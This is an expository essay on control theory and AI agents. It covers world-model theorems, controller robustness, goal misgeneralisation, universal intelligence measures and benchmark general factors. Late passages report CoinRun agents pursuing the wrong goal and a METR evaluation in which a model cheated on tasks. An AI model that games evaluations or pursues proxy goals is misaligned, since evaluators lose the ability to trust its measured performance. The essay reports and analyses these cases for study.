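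Like Wentworth's regulator, the agent could rely on a table that lists its first action for each bet, along with fixed instructions for carrying it out. In the house with the unlabelled switch, 40 entries would cover ten thresholds for each of the four probabilities. The extraction method would work as well on this table as on an agent that plans. But the table couldn't be used directly to answer a new question, such as how likely the house is to be warm in three hours. An observer who had extracted the probabilities could easily work this out.

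Richens and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, without showing whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows in a deeper sense. They defend the narrower claim that learning such a policy takes as much information as learning the dynamics. This implies that training a policy directly doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning how an environment works, but it doesn't show that the trained agent could apply what it has learned to goals of a different kind.

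The claim is still stronger than the good regulator theorem, under which even a constant policy counts as a model. It also avoids the problem with the rock on the beach, where we could find a model of the waves only by using what we already knew about them. Here the same procedure works for every agent and environment covered by the theorem, and its only input is the policy, so the information must come from the agent. The observer must still assume that the agent is competent. If an agent presses the red button in every bet out of habit, the observer will wrongly conclude that the furnace never lights.

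We can test whether an agent uses its internal representation by altering it, as Arghal and colleagues did with a language model's map of a grid. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt correctly to such changes already assumes that it has a causal model. This is a good objection to using the test to prove that a model exists, but it has less force if we already know that the policy encodes a model and are testing whether the agent relies on it.

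The table also becomes less plausible as the range of goals grows. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that could handle them all would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a model of the dynamics is an obvious candidate. But this is an argument about storage, like Wentworth's requirement that storing information carry a penalty, and it applies only to agents that handle a huge range of goals. The theorem relies only on the bets, and a table could store the answers to those.

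The method can also miss knowledge. An agent that understands the dynamics but plans badly will fail at many goals, so its choices may not reveal what it knows. Richens and colleagues say that probing the agent's internals might recover this knowledge.

The agent must also bet before it has any evidence. Trial and error, which works for the integral controller, fails when the first button press determines which result the agent needs. If the rules allowed a hundred practice tries first, an agent could start with no knowledge of p and still bet well. So these theorems are about what an agent must know to succeed without practice.

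### Breadth or quality?

How much an agent must know depends more on the range of goals it can achieve than on how well it controls the system. A simple policy for a single task holds at most n log m bits of information, however good the control. But an agent with many goals can need a policy from which the system's dynamics can be worked out to any desired accuracy, even if its control is poor, provided the goals are deep enough and the agent doesn't randomise.

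How well an agent performs still matters if it can choose at random, because its choices reveal nothing about what it knows unless it does better than chance. A wider range of goals requires more knowledge only if the new goals depend on facts that the old ones did not. According to Richens and colleagues, coping with changes in the setting requires still more knowledge, because success can depend on knowing which variables cause which.

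Counting goals doesn't reliably measure breadth. Suppose a machine offers one of the 40 bets at random each morning and pays the agent for each win. Playing this machine is a single task with a single reward, but playing it perfectly takes as much knowledge as accepting any of the 40 bets on request. This is consistent with the n log m limit, because the state must now include which bet is on offer and how many tries have succeeded, which makes n much larger.

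## Why does a controller that works in one setting fail in another?

A controller's success usually depends on facts about its setting, so it can fail when those facts change. For example, the integral controller multiplies a room's temperature error by 1 − gk at every step, where g is how many degrees one unit of the furnace setting adds and k is how strongly the controller responds to an error. Suppose k is 0.5 and we move the controller from a room with g = 1 to three other rooms.

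| g | Each step multiplies the error by | Size of a 1-degree error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 58 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 58 |

With g = 5, the furnace is so strong that each correction overshoots, and the room swings between too hot and too cold by more each time. With g = −1, raising the setting cools the room, as could happen with a heat pump wired backwards, so every correction makes the error worse.

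Nobody could predict this from the controller's record in the first room. They could work out from the record that g was 1 there, but not what g is next door. They could still calculate how much g can change before the controller fails. With k = 0.5, the controller keeps working as long as g stays positive and grows by less than a factor of 4. Engineers call this factor the gain margin.

Better performance can mean a smaller margin. A controller with k = 1 performs best in the first room because it removes the whole error in a single step. But its margin is only 2, so in the room with g = 3 it doubles the error at every step, while the slower controller halves it.

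### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a standard method of optimal control for linear systems with Gaussian noise. It minimises a single expected cost, which is the sum of the squared errors and the squared control effort. A filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and the controller multiplies this estimate by fixed gains.

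If the controller could measure the whole state exactly, the optimal gains would guarantee stability even with an actuator (the part that carries out the controller's commands) a little over half as strong as the designer assumed, or stronger by any factor. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margin is guaranteed once the filter is included.

Doyle's counterexample has only two state variables. Let q be the weight that the cost gives to errors relative to effort, and let σ be the intensity of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. Define

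f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the actuator is m times as strong as the designer assumed, the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f·d).

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, so an actuator 1 per cent too strong destabilises the system. Larger values of q and σ shrink this margin toward zero, and a similar condition limits how weak the actuator can be. The filter predicts the effect of each action from the assumed actuator strength. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate has an error that depends on the controller's own actions, and large gains feed that error back into the system.

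No controller performs better on average than this one in the setting it was designed for, yet it can fail in a setting that differs by 1 per cent. Doyle's result shows that some LQG controllers are fragile, so engineers have to check each design. He suggested designing the filter as if the system had extra disturbances. This makes the filter less accurate in the original setting but may give the controller a larger margin.

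### Suppressing some disturbances amplifies others

A controller can also fail because the disturbances change while the room stays the same. Suppose g = 1 and the weather alternates at each step between 3 degrees warmer and 3 degrees colder than average. The integral controller lowers the furnace setting after a warm reading, but by then the weather has turned cold. With k = 0.5, the room's temperature swings by 4 degrees either way, compared with 3 degrees if the setting never changed.

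| k | Error when the weather cools by 1 degree per step | Swing when the weather alternates by 3 degrees | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Someone who tested these controllers only in slowly changing weather would choose k = 1, which is the worst of the three when the weather alternates.

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that linear feedback generally faces a trade-off of this kind. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that values below 1 mean suppression and values above 1 mean amplification. In the form that Chen (2023), in *Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem*, proves, a stable feedback loop satisfies

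∫ ln S(ω) dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_q),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up, and p₁ to p_q are the growth rates of whatever would be unstable without feedback. If nothing would be unstable, the right-hand side is zero, and any suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to reduce disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. This contributes −2.3 to the integral, which the controller must offset by amplifying disturbances at higher frequencies that the hardware can still respond to. The table gives the average amplification over that range.

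| | Hardware responds up to 10 radians per second | Hardware responds up to 3 radians per second |
|---|---|---|
| Stable without feedback | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Errors grow e-fold per second without feedback | 1.8 | 15 |

Gunter Stein, a control engineer, used the integral in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* to analyse the X-29, an experimental aircraft that was unstable without feedback. He showed that the airframe's instability and the limited speed of its hardware restricted how robust any design could be. A similar constraint applies to systems that change in discrete steps. If a broom's tilt grows by a factor of a at each step, the base-2 logarithm of the amplification must average log₂ a over all frequencies. The data-rate theorem requires the same number of bits per step.

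Bode's integral has exceptions. For loops that respond to high frequencies more strongly than Chen's version allows, Frazzoli (2011), in *Lecture 16*, gives a formula with an extra negative term. These loops can therefore suppress disturbances at every frequency, but lags in real sensors and furnaces usually rule this out. The integral also covers only controllers that respond to errors, so it doesn't apply to a heater that uses an accurate weather forecast to change its setting before the weather changes.

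### Controllers that adjust themselves

One remedy is to let the controller adjust its own gains as it runs, which engineers call adaptive control. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive algorithms would stabilise any linear system in a broad class. The proofs assumed that the designer knew a limit on the system's complexity and, roughly speaking, how directly its output responds to its input.

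Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how these algorithms could fail in practice. A simplified heater shows the kind of problem they found. Suppose its designer ignores the delay between reading the temperature and changing the heat. In the designer's model, any positive k is safe and a larger k removes errors faster, so it seems sensible to increase k whenever there is an error:

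k(t+1) = k(t) + 0.0001 × error².

In the real room, with its one-step delay and g = 1, the heater becomes unstable once k passes 2. Even if the weather alternates by only 1 degree either way, the error never disappears, so k keeps rising. Starting from 0.5, k passes 2 after about 2,800 steps, so if each step is an hour, the heater runs for nearly four months before it fails. The growing errors then raise k even faster.

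The algorithms that Rohrs and colleagues studied adjust the controller's gain by accumulating the product of the error and another signal. If both contain a wave of the same frequency, the product can have a nonzero average, which makes the gain drift without limit. The drift eventually excites fast dynamics that the designer left out of the model. A reference signal at certain frequencies can start this process, as can a disturbance at any frequency, including a constant one. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, because every physical system has unmodelled dynamics and unknown disturbances, such as the 60 Hz hum from electrical wiring.

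The paper by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) was controversial. When a journal published it, an editor noted that it had caused years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

The heater's designer could prevent the drift by capping k, or by stopping adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold. But a safe cap depends on g, and the right threshold depends on the size of the disturbances, so both remedies require some of the knowledge that adaptation was supposed to replace.

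### Adapting without knowing which way to push

Adaptation can cope with surprising amounts of ignorance when the rest of the model is right. Stephen Morse, a control theorist, conjectured that no smooth controller with a single adjustable number could stabilise every system of the form

dx/dt = a·x + b·u

when a and b are unknown, including the sign of b. This is the problem of the room with g = −1, where the controller doesn't know which way to push. Nussbaum (1983), in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*, disproved the conjecture. A common version of his idea is

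u = k² cos(k) · x, with dk/dt = x².

The number k rises until x reaches zero. As k rises, cos k keeps changing sign, so the controller pushes one way and then the other, harder each time.

We can prove that this works by writing x² in terms of k. The rate of change of x² is 2(a + b·k² cos k)·x², and x² is also the rate of change of k. If x starts at x₀ and k starts at 0, it follows that

x² = x₀² + 2a·k + 2b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k).

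If k grew forever, the k² sin k term would eventually dominate and swing further and further above and below zero. The right-hand side would then be negative at some point, whatever the sign of b. But x² cannot be negative, so k must stop rising at some finite value, which requires x to go to zero.

The system can behave violently early in the search. Starting from x = 1 with a = 1, the formula gives a peak of about 2.3 if b = 1 and 7.1 if b = −1. Brogliato (1992) considers this early behaviour the main drawback of such controllers. Nikitin and Pratzel-Wolters (1991), in *Multiparameter, polynomial adaptive stabilizers*, describe the whole family of controllers for this problem as combining a rising gain with some kind of switching.

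The proof also assumes no disturbances. If a disturbance keeps pushing x away from zero, k never stops rising. The controller then keeps returning to values of k at which it pushes the wrong way, each time with a larger gain.

### A limit on what feedback can learn in time

Nussbaum's controller relies on the system being linear. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied what feedback can do when the shape of the dynamics is unknown:

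y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

Here y is the output, u is the control, w is noise of limited size and f is an unknown function. If the designer knew f, the controller could set u = −f(y), which would leave only the noise. Because f is unknown, its steepness matters. We measure steepness by L, the largest average slope of f between distant points, so that small jumps don't count.

Xie and Guo proved that if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, one feedback law keeps the output bounded for every such f. If L is at or above that value, every feedback law fails for some f.

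The law that works below the limit estimates f from the past output closest to the current one. When the closest past output is too far away for a good estimate, the law aims the next output at the middle of the range covered so far, so that more useful data will be nearby. Suppose the range is R wide and the latest output lies a distance d beyond all the others. The estimate of f can then be wrong by up to L·d, so, ignoring noise, the next output can land up to L·d − R/2 outside the range. The table starts with d = 1 and R = 3.

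| | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Next output | Up to 0.5 outside the range | Up to 1.5 outside the range |
| The one after | Inside the range | Up to 2.25 outside the range |
| The one after that | | Up to 3.38 outside the range |

With L = 2, the controller soon has data close to wherever the output lands. With L = 3, the output can escape by half as much again at every step, so the controller never catches up. In general, the worst case follows

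d(t+2) = (L + ½)·d(t+1) − L·d(t).

When L is above 1, d can keep growing only if (L + ½)² is at least 4L, which means L must be at least 3/2 + √2.

Extra knowledge raises the limit. If the designer knows f is symmetric, each observation gives the value of f at two points, and the limit becomes 4 by the same calculation. The theorem is about the worst possible f, so a controller may do well with a particular f that is much steeper than the limit. The theorem also assumes the designer knows exactly how much effect u has, which was unknown in the four rooms.

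Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys related limits, including one for a setting that keeps changing without the controller being able to see it. Suppose

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t) + noise,

and A switches between two values, A₁ and A₂, with probability p at each step. Feedback can keep the average of x² bounded if and only if

(A₂ − A₁)² × p(1 − p) < 1.

The left-hand side is the variance of A given its last value. The controller can cancel the average growth of x but not the growth caused by this uncertainty. If the two values of A differ by 2.5, feedback works when p is below 20 per cent or above 80 per cent. Frequent switching is no harder to handle than rare switching if it is equally predictable.

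### Two causal structures, one set of data

Some agents can't learn by trial and error because they have to respond correctly as soon as the setting changes. Richens and colleagues studied agents with many goals in a fixed setting. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead considers one goal in many altered settings, and concludes that an agent with low regret across enough of those settings must have learned an approximate causal model.

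Ordinary data might not be enough to tell cause from effect. Suppose a boiler room has a pump and an indicator lamp, each on half the time, and they are in the same state 90 per cent of the time. The pump may light the lamp when it runs, or the lamp's circuit may start the pump. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, however long somebody watches.

Suppose an agent can see the lamp and is offered a bet that the pump is running. The bet wins $1 if the pump is running and loses $2 if it isn't, so it is worth taking when the chance that the pump is running is above two thirds. Under both explanations, the agent should take the bet when the lamp is on. But the explanations lead to different decisions if somebody switches the lamp on by hand.

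| | The pump lights the lamp | The lamp's circuit starts the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the pump is running when the lamp is on normally | 90% | 90% |
| Chance the pump is running after somebody switches the lamp on | 50% | 90% |
| Best decision after somebody switches the lamp on | Refuse | Accept |

An agent that chooses correctly in the altered setting, other than by luck, must know something about the wiring that can't be inferred from the original data.

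An observer can also recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the person who switches on the lamp also starts the pump with probability r. If the pump lights the lamp, the chance that the pump is running is r + (1 − r)/2, so an optimal agent starts accepting the bet when r passes one third. An observer who sees the agent start accepting at that point can calculate the 50 per cent.

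Richens and Everitt prove their general result under these conditions:

- The agent knows what has changed but has no chance to practise in the altered setting.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables it is deciding about, just as the bet doesn't start the pump.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single policy is always best.
- The agent does well after any change that fixes a variable or alters its value by a set rule, and after any random mixture of such changes.
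- The description of the environment includes every common cause of its variables.

For almost every problem of this kind, an observer who knows the agent's optimal policies can work out the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's utility. The exceptions are rare cases, such as a variable that changes how much the outcome varies but not its average. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to it, although the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change.

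The integral controller doesn't contradict this theorem, which is about agents that have to be right immediately. The controller copes with any constant disturbance without a causal model, but it needs several steps and makes errors along the way. The theorem's fourth condition is also very demanding, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal less about the causal structure.

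### Remembering which setting this is

An agent that isn't told what has changed has to infer it from what happens and then remember it. Suppose an agent might be in a room with g = 1 or one with g = −1, and it reads 15°C when the target is 20°C. It should raise the setting in one room and lower it in the other. A theorem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) implies that if the agent's memory is the same in both rooms, it will often be wrong in at least one of them.

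The theorem allows for agents that are only nearly optimal. Suppose the agent always reaches a decision of this kind, and its total loss compared with the best policy for each room is at most a tenth of the loss from a wrong decision. It must then decide correctly at least 90 per cent of the time in each room, so anyone who could read its memory when it decides could tell the rooms apart at least as often.

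Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a simulated corridor that forks into an upper and a lower arm. The agent can see which arm it has to reach. One version of the world swaps the "up" and "down" actions, and most of the agents are not told which version they are in. The table gives average success rates over eight training runs.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
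| A short window of recent steps | 88% |
| Recurrent networks, which carry information forward | 75–78% |
| No memory, but told which version it is in | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told which version it is in | 78% |

An agent without memory could succeed half the time by always choosing the same action at the fork. The trained one did worse because its training on the two versions conflicted, and it was often still at the fork when time ran out. Giving one of the recurrent networks the answer hardly helped (last row), which suggests that their failures came largely from difficulties in training.

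When the agents first reached the fork, a classifier could not identify from their internal values which version they were in. After the agents had tried an arm and returned, the classifier was right at least 97 per cent of the time for agents with memory and 50 per cent of the time for the agent without memory.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't really test it. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each version of ForkWorld, which never has to guess which way the controls work. Nothing in the corridor shows this, so even a perfect learner has to guess at first, and no agent can come close enough to the best policy without being told the version.

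### The right skills and the wrong goal

The heater with g = −1 fails because it loses control of the temperature. A learned policy can also fail while staying in control, by steering toward the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

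"Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so they couldn't be told apart by reward, just as the two wirings couldn't be told apart by the data from the boiler room. Training on many levels doesn't solve this problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, the standard agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end.

Varying the coin's position during training helps much more. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins placed at random in the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun*, another agent kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any information about reward there, and the researchers report that it learned to pursue the coin. Both solutions depend on the agent encountering the relevant change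 before the final test.

More recent evidence suggests that language models can have milder versions of this problem. For example, Arghal and colleagues observed language models habitually fetching useless keys.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that researchers should test AI agents as behavioural scientists test animals, by changing their surroundings and observing how they respond. The position paper includes no new experiments of this kind, but it collects earlier cases in which policies with similar scores behaved very differently.

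In a 2021 study of simulated robots, Tim Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to switching its motors fully on or fully off. It scored as well as conventional controllers on standard tests, but the constant switching could damage a real robot. This is partly a flaw in the score, which could have included a penalty for wear if its designers had anticipated the problem.

In 2023, Antonin Raffin and colleagues compared learned walking policies with simple oscillators that move a robot's legs in a fixed rhythm. These blind controllers were competitive on the usual tests. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned policies became much worse, while the oscillators kept working because they didn't use the sensors. But the cruise control that never measured the car's speed failed on a hill. Sensors help a controller respond to changes in the world, but they also make it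 vulnerable to sensor faults, so neither kind of controller is more robust in general.

Even a small change to the test can affect the results. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Claas Voelcker and colleagues in which standard learning algorithms ranked differently on two supposedly equivalent versions of a task. Anyone who used either ranking to choose an algorithm would be relying on a detail of the test that nobody meant to measure.

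Behavioural tests can reveal such differences, but only under the changes testers think to make. A tester who varied CoinRun's enemies and obstacles but always left the coin at the right end of the level could give an agent a perfect score without learning whether it was pursuing the coin.

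## When is one number enough, and what do several numbers add?

One number is enough to rank systems if one of them is better in every setting, if the purpose of the ranking determines how much each setting counts, or if scores in different settings rise and fall together.

One number is most easily enough when one system dominates the other, because any positive weights then give the same order. When neither dominates, a purpose can supply the weights. Someone buying a heater for a cabin they use only in January can ignore how it performs in May. Rough weights are often good enough. Controller A ranked below B only when the first setting's weight was less than 3/7, so anyone who expects that setting at least half the time can choose A.

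If heaters that do well in October nearly always do well in January too, any reasonable choice of weights gives nearly the same ranking.

### An average over every computable environment

Some researchers have looked for weights that don't depend on any particular purpose. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1, and give an agent with policy π the score

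Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum is over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in each. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

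Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight because intelligent agents seem to prefer simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but its next value is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which carry the most weight in its score.

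The weights depend only on an environment's complexity, meaning the length of its description, and not on its difficulty. An environment can have very intricate rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

According to Legg and Hutter, the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on their measure of intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that records how much reward each action has brought, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. That ranking seems right for a measure of generality, but it wouldn't show which program plays chess better.

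Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition and left practical tests for later. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. This objection is strong if we want the score to predict performance, because the settings in which people use a system don't occur in proportion to 2^(−K).

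### How much the reference machine matters

The definition also doesn't specify which reference machine to use. Switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 10 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly the choice of machine can affect the scores. They take AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine, and imagine an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If a different machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, the same agent scores at most 0.01 on that machine, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

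Conversely, for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. If the agent has a finite lifetime, some machine even gives all policies the same score. Its programs begin with random bits that scramble the agent's actions, so the agent's choices make no difference.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and we might hope to exclude them. We could allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs, but somebody would then have to choose the standard machine. Another approach was to derive which machines are natural from how easily machines imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution.

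These results show that the formula can't be used to determine which of two agents is more intelligent until somebody chooses a machine, and that choice sets the weights. They leave open whether ordinary machines would give different rankings.

Dominance can't replace the weights here. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no policy dominates another. Suppose one heater comes on at 64°F and another at 65°F. We can imagine a house that stays warm forever if the heater comes on at 64°F and freezes forever if it doesn't, and a second house where the reverse happens. Each heater therefore does better than the other in one of the houses. Dominance is useful only when we can exclude such houses.

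### Equal weights and no free lunch

If the list of settings is finite, we could weight them all equally. But if the list contains every possibility, equal weights make all learning methods equally good.

Suppose a house needed heating on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and two programs predict whether it will need heating on Thursday and Friday. One predicts that it will need heating on both days, and the other predicts that it will need heating on neither. The table shows how many days each program gets right.

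| What happens on Thursday and Friday | "Same as before" | "Opposite of before" |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on both days | 2 | 0 |
| Heating on Thursday only | 1 | 1 |
| Heating on Friday only | 1 | 1 |
| No heating | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

This is an example of a no-free-lunch theorem. For yes-or-no predictions like these, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states that every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2.

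A similar theorem covers search algorithms, which look for good solutions by trying one option after another. If an algorithm beats random search on some problems, it must lose by the same total amount on the rest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, derives this from a more general formula:

average performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on problem f).

The probability P(f) is how likely problem f is to come up in the world, and the performance is how well the algorithm does on that problem. An algorithm does well overall if it performs best on the most likely problems.

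Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, uses equal weights, without recommending them, to show that any preference between algorithms depends on an assumption about the problems. For example, scientists often compare methods on data they have held back and keep the one that predicts it best. Under equal weights, keeping the worst one works just as well. To justify keeping the best one, we need some reason to think that real problems favour it. Knowing that they aren't all equally likely isn't enough, because they might be unequal in a way that favours the worst method.

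In practice we often have such a reason. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem for a list of equally likely problems. All search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling a problem's results among its options always gives another problem on the list. Suppose a furnace heats a room to 10, 15, 20 and 25°C at its four settings. The list would have to include furnaces that give those temperatures in every other order, such as 20, 10, 25 and 15°C. Real furnaces get hotter as we turn them up, so a search that uses this pattern can beat random guessing. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people care about are unlikely to meet the condition.

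So the theorem isn't a good argument against averaging over a realistic list of settings. Weighting every possibility equally means assuming that the past doesn't help predict the future, which few people believe.

### General factors in people

When scores are correlated, researchers can summarise them in one number without choosing the weights themselves. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, g. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores.

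These percentages depend on the method. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* analysed four tests taken by thousands of volunteers. The first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance, accounted for 55 per cent of the variance, while a general factor accounted for 40 per cent. The component's share is higher because it includes some variance peculiar to each test, whereas the factor includes only variance the tests share. If every pair of four tests correlated at 0.4, the component's share would be (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 55 per cent and the factor's would be 40 per cent. Even with four unrelated tests, the first component would account for 25 per cent.

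The best evidence for using g as a scalar is that it doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that when many people take two different sets of varied tests, the g factors from the two sets correlate highly, so they rank people in much the same way.

Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a single ability that affects scores on every test or only a summary of several abilities that tend to go together. The answer doesn't matter for ranking people, but it does if we want to know whether training one ability will improve the others.

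### General factors in AI systems

AI models also tend to do well or badly across benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which studied the most advanced models, the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for a component based on five benchmarks.

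These results support measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model.

Suppose the general factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance on a benchmark, and scores follow a bell curve. If we pick two models at random, the one with more general ability will do better on that benchmark five times in six, so predicting the better model from general ability alone would be wrong one time in six. If the factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, the prediction would be wrong one time in four.

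The share also depends on which models we compare. Larger models tend to do better on many tests at once, so a sample of large and small models makes the general factor look stronger. Someone choosing among the best few models is comparing a narrower range of general ability. Suppose 80 per cent of the variance on a benchmark is general and 20 per cent is specific to it. If the variance of the general part is only a quarter as large among the best models, and the specific part stays the same, the general share falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 50 per cent. A general score therefore helps least when the candidates are close, which is probably when people most want to consult it.

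A large first component doesn't prove that an ability is general, either. If eight of ten benchmarks test mathematics and correlate with each other at 0.9, while the other two are unrelated to them or to each other, the first component accounts for 73 per cent of the total variance but none of the variance in those two. This can't explain the result for the 156 models, because all ten benchmarks were strongly related to the general factor. But benchmarks outside those ten could still measure something else. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* makes this point and proposes tests of more basic mental abilities.

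Some analyses find separate abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study by Burnell and colleagues that found distinct factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so a single score would have lost a good deal of information.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a test of programming, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, which suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. However, some of the paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.04 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.87 and 0.89. The same shortage of data is a reason to be cautious about the paper's figure of 90 per cent.

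What the first factor misses may be more than noise. *AI Cartography* (2026) points out that a strict single-factor model treats it all as noise, while many leaderboards treat each benchmark as a measure of an unrelated ability. We can't tell from either assumption whether a benchmark predicts anything outside the test. *One Capability or Many?* found that tests of structure and tests of prediction give conflicting results for benchmarks for economic work, so a strong general factor doesn't guarantee useful predictions.

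### One curve and two horizons

Even a good measure of a single ability can leave out important information. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires success 80 per cent of the time.

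The two horizons can rank models differently. Here are two imaginary systems that become less reliable as tasks get longer.

| Length of task | System A succeeds | System B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 33% |

System A has a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 30 minutes. System B's horizons are 4 hours and 1 hour. A is better for long tasks if somebody can check the results and discard the failures, while B is better for short tasks that have to be right. Reporting both horizons would reveal this, because together they show how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer, as well as how long a task each system can attempt.

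The score also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a 50 per cent horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. METR has also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Which of the three numbers to use depends on the reader's purpose, so no amount of extra testing would settle it. Someone who wants to rely on the model's work should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating needs a different test, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Reporting the rate of cheating separately would help both.

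### When a second number helps

A second number is most useful if it is fairly independent of the first. Suppose one score correlates with job performance at 0.5, so it accounts for 25 per cent of the variance, and another correlates at 0.4, so it accounts for 16 per cent by itself. If the two scores are unrelated, together they account for 41 per cent. If they correlate with each other at 0.6, they account for only about 27 per cent, so the second score adds very little.

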